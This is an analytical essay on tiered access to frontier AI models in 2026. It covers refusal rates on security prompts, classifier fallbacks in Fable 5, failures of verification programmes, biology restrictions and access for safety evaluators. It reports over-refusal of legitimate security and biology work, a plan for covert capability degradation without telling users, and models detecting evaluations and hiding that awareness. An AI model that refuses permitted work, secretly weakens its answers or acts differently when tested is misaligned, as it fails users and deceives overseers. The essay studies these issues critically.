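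Campbell and colleagues checked their text search for refusals by having three people read 200 answers. The readers counted 35% as refusals, while the search counted 50%, so the team regards its refusal rates as upper bounds. That may be wrong for the overall rate. The search flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 answers were probably chosen to be about half flagged and half unflagged. If so, the published figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals, and that the search missed five refusals among the other 100. Because the full set contains far more unflagged answers, these errors would roughly cancel out and leave a true rate of about 12%. The rates for particular tasks could still be far off.

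Campbell and colleagues compared prompts that contain attack vocabulary with prompts that don't. They describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they did not match the prompts in pairs. A student who writes "exploit" may be asking for something more dangerous than a student who doesn't, so the word itself may not have caused the refusal.

The study also covers only single messages and did not test AI agents. A student can reword a refused request and may lose only a minute, but an agent responding to an attack on its own may not try again. The team warns that the agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

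The results don't show how often current products block defenders. The three models were about two years old by mid-2026, and the refusals came from the models themselves. In Fable 5, separate classifiers do much of the blocking, and Anthropic can adjust them without retraining the model.

### Claims of authorisation

Unexpectedly, students in the study who mentioned their authorisation got more refusals. Prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published rates imply there were only about ten. The list of phrases that counted as a claim was also loose. It included "our network" and "defender", so a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, might have counted.

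Campbell and colleagues tested the effect more directly by removing the claims from refused prompts. In one prompt, a student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a team for a competition. Llama refused. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to mention only a challenge and a wish to improve skills, Llama helped. Across all the prompts with claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but chance may account for some of the improvement. Models can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, and the researchers don't report resending the refused prompts unchanged.

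There could be good reason to distrust claims of permission. Suppose one in every 100 people who ask for an exploit is a criminal, and that 60% of the criminals claim to have permission, compared with 20% of everyone else, most of whom see no need to mention it. Then about one in 34 of the people who claim permission is a criminal, so the claim nearly triples the probability that the person is a criminal. A model that accepted such claims would help people like the hacker in Addis Ababa, who told the models he used that his targets had authorised the work.

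Training alone cannot fully solve this problem, because a criminal can type the same claim as a defender. A developer needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check, and must collect it outside the conversation. The study therefore supports verification programmes, even if its exact percentages are unreliable. It does not show that any particular programme works, since none of the students had gone through one.

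### Complaints about Fable 5 and the 95% figure

Security professionals began complaining about Fable 5 within a day of its release on 9 June. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's security group X-Force, who wrote that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Her example is plausible because the classifiers also check what the model reads, so a blog post about an attack can trigger them even if the user only wants a summary.

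Tech Jack Solutions (2026) relayed reports that other programmers also encountered false positives on ordinary questions about servers and system settings, though nobody had counted the cases. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats, and that the company was working to reduce them as fast as possible.

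Anthropic's early data seemed to show a much smaller problem. On average, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Tech Jack Solutions pointed out that nobody outside the company had verified this figure, but even if it is accurate, the complaints could also be true.

Suppose 2% of sessions are security work and 80% of those fall back, adding 1.6 percentage points to the overall fallback rate. If 3% of all other sessions also fall back, the total is about 4.5%, and Anthropic can truthfully report that over 95% of sessions had no fallback. Even if every security session fell back, the total would be just under 5%. An average over all users therefore gives almost no information about a small group whose work the classifiers target.

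The average also treats a session with one fallback the same as a session with 20. And it can improve when security workers give up on Fable 5 and use another model, because they are no longer counted. A more useful figure would be the fallback rate among people whose security work Anthropic has verified. Anthropic could calculate this from its records, at least for customers whose requests it stores.

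People rarely post about ordinary answers, so a day of angry posts about refusals can't show how often Fable 5 blocked security work. But Anthropic's later statements support the main complaint. The company said it had knowingly blocked many harmless requests, and in October it was still telling security users to expect high fallback rates. In August, Axios reported high refusal rates for models from Anthropic and other companies.

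### When verification fails

Verification should spare legitimate users most of these blocks, but it can fail. On 19 August, nine days after OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, approved users began reporting that they had lost access, several of them in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. One had passed verification on 11 August. Another, who had used the programme for more than a month, found only a page inviting new applicants to start.

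OpenAI replied in the forum that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users, who would have to verify their identity again. On its help page, OpenAI said it had corrected a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised, but did not promise to restore access for people who reapplied.

Several users who reapplied reported that the new check rejected them, and two said they could no longer start it after three failed attempts. The user who had held access for more than a month reapplied on the support team's advice and was then declared ineligible. Support confirmed that the technical issue had caused the original loss of access, but said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

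These accounts come from people who had trouble, so they don't show how many others got back in without difficulty. The posters did not say where they worked, and OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected. If the original problem was that the system had approved people it shouldn't have, some of those rejected may never have met the requirements. OpenAI did not make clear whether this was the case, and the users had no way to find out.

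According to OpenAI's help page in August, Daybreak verification allowed no retries or appeals. By late November, OpenAI let people try again if the verification page offered another attempt, but support staff still could not overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. A researcher whom the system wrongly rejects may therefore not know what to change before trying again.

Account security can also shut out legitimate users. People who lose all their keys but still have a recovery code must wait 48 hours before completing recovery. The delay makes it harder for a thief to take over the account, but it could also lock a user out for a whole weekend, which is when Hugging Face's staff needed help. People whose employer manages their account can't meet the requirements as individuals, because OpenAI doesn't offer the necessary security settings on those accounts, so they depend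 on their organisation getting access.

An approved user can still get the public safeguards by mistake, because a program that uses the API has to request Daybreak in each message. Seeing a model in the list or getting an ordinary answer doesn't prove that Daybreak's looser safeguards are on. A user might conclude that Daybreak is too strict when it was never active.

Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says the reports help it make its safeguards more precise. This may help later users with the same problem, but it doesn't get the work done for the user who filed the report.

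### Measuring the lost work

No study has yet measured how much defensive work goes undone because of tiered access. Refusal rates are a poor substitute because they don't measure how much time people lose to each refusal. Suppose a hospital security engineer sends 30 requests in a week and the model blocks six. An older model answers three of them well enough, and two more succeed after five minutes of rewording. The sixth request was for an exploit that would have shown whether to disconnect a server, and the engineer spends two days finding out by hand. Another engineer with the same 20% refusal rate could lose only half an hour.

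To measure the loss, researchers would have to compare what similar defenders accomplish with different access, such as how many confirmed flaws they repair or how many hours they take to contain an attack. Comparing approved users with everyone else would be misleading because people who pass verification are probably more skilled and motivated. A developer with a backlog of qualified applicants could avoid this problem by using a lottery to decide whom to admit first. Until the rest got access, any difference between the two groups beyond chance would be due to the tier.

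OpenAI could make a rougher comparison using the August lockout, by checking whether people who lost Daybreak Blue repaired fewer flaws in the following weeks than similar users who kept it. The result would be trustworthy only if the technical issue affected users more or less at random. OpenAI would also need to ask users about their repairs, because its own records contain mainly users' prompts and the model's answers.

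## Restrictions on biology and their cost to biodefence

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, which permanently removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. If researchers learn that people are vulnerable to a virus, they need a vaccine, a treatment or a test that reveals outbreaks early, and these take far longer to develop than a patch. Protection may also fade, and microbes can evolve resistance to a drug.

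AI shortens only some of the steps in developing a vaccine or drug. The biotechnology company Basecamp Research (2026) says that choosing which part of a pathogen a vaccine should target can take months of laboratory work, and that its own AI model can replace several weeks of that work with a single conversation. Researchers must still test the candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that laboratory tests of newly designed proteins take weeks, and that a protein that binds tightly to its target is only the first step towards a drug. Animal studies, human trials and manufacturing come later. Even for Covid-19, when development was exceptionally fast, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and Britain did not authorise its first vaccine until that December.

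A head start therefore achieves less in biology. Suppose a vaccine takes 24 months to develop and attackers get an equally capable model after six. People are then exposed for 18 months instead of 24, a reduction of 25%. By the earlier formula, a software vendor with 24 months of repairs and the same head start would reduce its exposure by about 44%, because each patch helps as soon as it is ready, whereas a vaccine protects nobody until it is finished. Vaccine developers must also guess which pathogen an attacker would choose.

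Vaccines take a long time to develop, so defenders will still be working on theirs when a six-month restriction ends. This weakens the argument for giving a few defenders early access and then releasing the model to everyone, and it strengthens the argument for delaying attackers. A developer that restricts a model for years has to give vaccine researchers access early on, because they need it throughout development. Stockpiled protective equipment, one of the preparations Toner lists, works against many pathogens.

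### What Fable 5 blocks

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests. HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic's classifiers sent these requests to Opus 4.8, while selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5 with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic accepted many false positives, as it did in security, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

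On 7 August Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier, which it said reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or learn biology, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks. Dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

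The 85% figure provides almost no evidence about the update's effect on biodefence, because Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Fable 5.1 kept sending research and development questions to Opus models, so the update could have removed many fallbacks without helping vaccine researchers.

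Anthropic blocks such questions partly because protective and harmful research can look the same. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked every request about dangerous viruses or toxins would therefore block some work that protects people from them.

### The case for strictness

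Anthropic is strict mainly because it found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities the actor could not get elsewhere. It also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state already has laboratories and trained staff, so even help with planning or analysis could speed up its work.

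Anthropic tested the later Mythos 5.1 with expert attempts to misuse it, automated evaluations and a tabletop exercise in which biologists worked with AI experts. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but did not reach the next risk tier in the company's safety policy. Anthropic was judging its own product, however, and a tabletop exercise can't establish whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

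The possible scale of harm can justify strictness even if misuse is very unlikely. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and each wrongly blocked request wastes $10. Blocking a request would then be worthwhile if answering it had more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a pandemic. Almost any question about a virus might meet that test. But answering a vaccine researcher's request also has some chance of preventing a pandemic, and a calculation that leaves this out will always favour blocking. The right decision depends on which chance is larger, and nobody has measured either.

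In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The report described five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026, including work on making viruses more dangerous and on toxins from venom. According to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, such users rarely ask a model outright for a weapon, and instead ask for specialised help with one small step at a time (Leong, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, 2026).

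None of this proves that the scientists meant harm. Anthropic withheld their names because exposure could damage legitimate research. In one case it judged that Claude's help had been mainly clerical, such as data analysis and help with designing a study. In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of risky virology, argues that experiments like those in the first case can't produce anything useful and that the only reason to do them today is to threaten or harm. If he is right, blocking them does not hinder biodefence. Virologists who defend such experiments say the results can show which natural strains to watch for.

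The cases also show that determined users are hard to keep out. In one case, the operator regained access within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. Some users of the operator's platform kept reaching Claude through customers with zero data retention, whose requests Anthropic does not store. Other developers' models may also answer requests that Anthropic blocks. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against such uses.

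### A trial with novices

The best direct evidence against strict restrictions comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial is reassuring about those novices and those models, since nearly everyone failed even with AI. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

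Models have also improved since then. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the problems that at least one human expert could, while the much smaller Haiku 4.5 solved 36.8%. On problems that no expert had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded about 30% of the time, often in only one or two of five attempts. Anthropic built this test itself, but Genentech and Roche got comparable results with a similar one.

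Both tests measure data analysis on a computer. A novice who can't keep cells alive may fail however well the model analyses data, so the trial's result might still hold for novices with 2026 models. It is much weaker evidence about experts, who already have the practical skills that novices lack. The users in Anthropic's five cases were scientists, and the company's uplift argument depends largely on people like them. To settle the question for experts, researchers would have to repeat the trial with trained biologists and current models, using harmless tasks that need similar skills.

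### Verified access for life scientists

Vetted biologists can avoid some of the restrictions through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. Anthropic said in a post on 27 August that it had enrolled the first participants. On 1 September it made Mythos 5.1 available through the programme, at first only to a set of American organisations, and said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Life science researchers could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 was released, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

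The programme is for life sciences professionals whose work the public safeguards obstruct. It covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and loosens the biology safeguards enough for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay on. A member designing a protein to block a virus can therefore use Mythos 5.2 for work that Fable would redirect to an Opus model.

By default, Anthropic keeps requests to Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. This may deter drug companies, which guard unpublished molecules closely. Anthropic has developed a system that runs the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, security customers who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't extend this exception to life scientists.

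OpenAI's access arrangements depend more on the applicant's institution than Anthropic's do. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program offers less restricted services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. On its application form for biology research, OpenAI asks for proof of identity, an organisational affiliation and the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must also be consistent with the institution's mission. Anthropic says its Mythos access is for vetted individuals as well as organisations, so it may suit an independent scientist better.

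A respectable affiliation is weaker evidence of good intentions than these rules suggest. In one of Anthropic's five cases, the researcher worked in what the company called a credible institutional context but had hidden that they were connecting from an unsupported region. In another, the work was planned for a military research institute and might have fitted its mission. A developer would learn more by checking the project itself and how the laboratory controls dangerous material.

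### What biologists lose

Anthropic said Fable 5 was unusable for professional biology, and OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". These admissions are evidence that working biologists lose something, but they don't show how many projects stopped or how long others were delayed. The complaints that greeted Fable 5 are weak evidence of lost biodefence research. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* attributes the backlash to AI researchers, who objected to the rerouting of questions on biology, chemistry and security.

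Anthropic's protein experiments give a rough idea of the loss on one task. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed small proteins to bind to given targets, and outside laboratories tested the results. When each model worked on all its targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's succeeded, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical project. To get ten working proteins, a laboratory would have to test about 37 designs from Mythos Preview, 44 from Opus 4.8, or 67 to 100 at the usual rate. Opus 4.8 succeeded on one difficult target, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed.

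A biologist limited to Opus 4.8 would therefore have kept most of the benefit. Withholding Mythos Preview would likewise have denied an attacker little on this task, so the case for restricting it has to rest on other tasks. Later versions also scored similarly on a newer protein design test, with Mythos 5.2 at 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards at 82.6%. But the public Opus 5.5 reroutes dual-use questions about molecular design, so the safeguards may hinder an unverified biologist more than the difference between the models does.

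The loss could matter more for dangerous pathogens. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bind to part of Nipah virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation. Such a protein might be the starting point for a treatment. Anthropic says its best designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in a public competition. It adds in a footnote that this comparison covers only entries aimed at the same region of the virus's surface protein, and that a competitor's design for another region was about as good as its own. A skilled team without Mythos could evidently do comparable work.

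Such work also requires more than permission to use the model. In the experiment with many targets, each model could use up to 12,500 hours on high-end chips to run specialised protein software. Anthropic offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but in August biologists and chemists could spend them only on Opus models.

Biologists also have tools outside the restricted tier. In July, Basecamp Research made its models for designing antibiotics and choosing vaccine targets available through Claude. In laboratory tests, 97% of the antibiotics the company had designed with César de la Fuente's group at the University of Pennsylvania were active against priority pathogens. Opus 5, a public model, also did routine chemical analysis well. It took 19 minutes to calculate a sample's purity from a laboratory's raw files, and got 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

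Rerouting can make research harder to reproduce, because two models may have contributed to one analysis. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat any analysis that important decisions depend on. Following this advice adds time to work that the classifier never refused.

Losing a week matters more during an outbreak. Suppose design takes four months of a 24-month vaccine project. If a restricted model cuts that to two months and a public one cuts it to two and a half, a laboratory without access to the restricted model would finish the vaccine about two weeks later. Between outbreaks, that delay may do little harm. If a disease were killing 1,000 people a day and the vaccine would have stopped it, the delay would mean 14,000 more deaths. Developers could avoid much of that risk by approving outbreak laboratories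 for access before anyone knows which pathogen they will have to study.

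## Effects on AI safety research and independent testing

AI safety researchers often have to study the model itself, whereas biologists mostly use it as a tool. Restricting access can therefore take away both the subject of safety research and the means of doing it. It can also limit independent testing, one of the few ways the public can check what developers claim about their models.

Outside researchers often can't study the version of a model that matters most. In June 2026, a university could test Fable 5, but not the less restricted Mythos 5 that Anthropic's partners used for security work. Researchers outside the upper tiers also can't use the strongest model to write code, run experiments or read thousands of transcripts. Those with access may publish results that nobody else can reproduce, because a second team would need the same model, safeguards and surrounding software, called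 the harness. OpenAI says the harness can change how a system uses tools and recovers from mistakes.

Researchers may also test a weaker or altered model without knowing it. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 problems, an older model could solve 60%, and 200 of the problems trigger a fallback to the older model. The researchers would measure 76%. If they used the API without setting up a fallback and counted each blocked request as a failure, they would measure 64%. They can correct either figure if Anthropic tells them which requests it blocked. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model for which it would not have disclosed this in some cases.

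### Hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic published a 319-page system card, a document about a model's tests and safeguards, when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. In one paragraph, Anthropic said it planned to make Fable 5 less effective at helping users build the most advanced language models, without notifying them. Its examples of such work were the systems that run a model's first and largest stage of training, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

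Unlike the visible fallback for security and biology, the hidden limits would let Fable 5 itself keep answering, but less well. Anthropic said it could do this by changing the prompt before it reached the model, shifting the model's internal states in a chosen direction while it generated an answer (called steering), or retraining a small set of the model's parameters. Because the limits would be hidden, a user who received a mediocre design might blame the idea behind it.

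Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If together they sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer, compared with 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1% of traffic.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but such a ban mainly slows companies that comply with it.

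Two days later, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because users who can see when a safeguard triggers can reword their requests until it doesn't. It said a visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be aimed more narrowly, with few false positives, and let Anthropic release the model sooner. But Anthropic had announced the hidden limits publicly, which weakens this reasoning. A rival with money could compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models and work out where they got worse, though a graduate student probably couldn't afford to.

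Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work building models. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for security and biology, but asked why it had not built one for AI research. The different treatment made him suspect that the company was protecting its lead.

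Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase its power over them. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

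Understanding AI also reported concern that the limits would keep academics from benchmarking Fable 5. The limits would have most affected researchers measuring how much the model could speed up AI development. Those results help show how soon AI systems might be able to improve themselves, and the hidden limits would have lowered them. A researcher could have unknowingly published a falsely reassuring figure, and a second team using Fable 5 would probably have confirmed it.

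On the evening of 10 June, about a day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, but it kept the limits themselves. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the remaining limits. It argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if some are commercial, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

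Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for the two models suggests that the motives were mixed, since one heading calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". It describes classifiers that cover the same topics as before and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Flagged requests now follow the same fallback rules as those about security and biology, and Anthropic gives API customers a reason when it blocks a request.

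Researchers can now label or discard the affected answers, but they still can't find out how well Fable 5 would have done. Anthropic's two verification programmes don't solve this, because they are meant for security and the life sciences. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields and doesn't mention AI development. It is unclear whether Anthropic has dropped the limit or left it out of the summary.

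### Which research needs which access

Access restrictions hinder researchers who need to see how a model produces its answers more than those who need only the answers. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, wants developers and evaluators to agree on the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for increasing depths of access. Some research also requires records of how the developer built the model.

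| Access | What the researcher can use | Research it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Benchmarks, attempts to get round safeguards, studies of how the model treats users |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Measuring the model's confidence, searching more efficiently for harmful answers |
| White-box | The weights and internal states, or tools for experimenting on them | Tracing how the model reaches an answer, retraining it to reveal suppressed skills |
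| Development records | Earlier versions, training data, logs, interviews with staff | Finding out why a model misbehaves and whether the developer would notice |

Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what access outside researchers need in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), using published research and interviews with researchers. They proposed that developers offer a research API, which would let researchers do more with a model than ordinary customers can while the developer kept the weights. The proposal extends Shevlane's idea of structured access to people who want to examine a model.

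Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only a model's answers will miss some of its failures, because they can try only the prompts they think of. Auditors with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, or briefly retrain the model to see whether a skill that seemed absent comes back. Casper and colleagues also thought that auditors needed information about training and deployment, and that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks low.

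The argument for deeper access is stronger when models can recognise tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was often aware that it was being evaluated, and did not always mention this in its reasoning. A black-box tester who sees good behaviour can't tell whether the model would behave as well in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers could inhibit the internal states that represent this awareness and measure what changed. An outsider would need white-box access to repeat the experiment.

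Open-weight models give anyone white-box access, so outsiders can do much in-depth research without permission. But these models trail the best closed ones by months, and a method that works on a weaker model may fail on one that is better at detecting when it is being tested.

### Safe harbour for uninvited researchers

Even black-box research can get a researcher banned, because an attempt to test a safeguard looks like an attempt to defeat it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and disclosing what they find responsibly. Developers could let an independent party, such as a university, decide who counts as a genuine researcher. The proposal matters most for researchers the developer would not have chosen, including its critics.

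Developers have adopted parts of this idea. Anthropic, for example, used an external bug bounty to test the cyber safeguards on Fable 5. A bounty lets outsiders attack particular safeguards, but it doesn't necessarily protect researchers who study other kinds of failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have opened their models much further to testers they select themselves.

Even if OpenAI promised not to ban researchers for testing its safeguards, it might still flag a researcher as high risk after they spent a week attacking GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. From then on, the researcher would be testing a stricter system than ordinary users have. A safe harbour for tiered models would therefore have to guarantee researchers the same safeguards as the users they are trying to protect, or at least notice when the safeguards differ.

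### Government institutes and contracted evaluators

Government testers have had deeper access for some time. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes itself as among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the two institutes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI also said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved before training was complete) and the versions it planned to launch. The assessors included both institutes and three private evaluators: METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers; and Pattern Labs.

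Outside testers can receive versions of Anthropic's models with and without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, cyber safeguards and behavior. Such tests can give the public information it would not otherwise get. For example, AISI's report that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened network depended on testing them with OpenAI's safeguards off.

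Competing AI developers have occasionally given each other access to their models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some external safeguards disabled (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A university using the same models through an ordinary account would have faced the normal safeguards.

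Until late 2026, even favoured evaluators mostly had to rely on what a developer gave them. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, described in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR had five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator in this position has to know what to ask, and may never learn of a worrying experiment that nobody mentions.

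### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic. According to his pledge, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

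By late November the two companies had made these arrangements:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrowly defined review |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff |
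| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

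Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, METR. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. METR's staff have company computers and office space, but customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

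Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into tiers, much as it does its customers. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October. The consultancy Accenture was also an evaluator but had more limited access.

OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names its four evaluators. Each has a defined task, and none can look around as freely as an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek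 Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators before the company fired him, said OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI can limit Apollo's review to agreed claims, models and periods, and can withhold information for reasons of security or intellectual property, but not because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can at least tell a clean result from an incomplete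 one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its own limits as an essential part of the agreement.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners for valuable work, but thinks the programme's terms fall short of what Altman promised.

Access also doesn't guarantee independence. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR has disclosed the social ties. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, so it should be able to hire more people, but it still won't have the legal authority to compel answers that a bank inspector, the comparison Amodei used, has.

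Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work and the two companies already ran a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

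Even a perfectly independent evaluator would not make results reproducible by others. When METR reports on an Anthropic training run, a university can read the conclusion but can't repeat the analysis. The best practical check would be a second evaluator with the same access, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published arrangements provide for one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which may help outsiders who can't rerun those tests judge how far to trust them.

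### When AI models do the research

Restrictions on using a model as a research tool matter more as models become able to do safety research themselves. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers running on Opus 4.8 had mitigated all ten failures they targeted. If such results hold up elsewhere, who can do safety research will increasingly depend on access to strong models and the money to run them.

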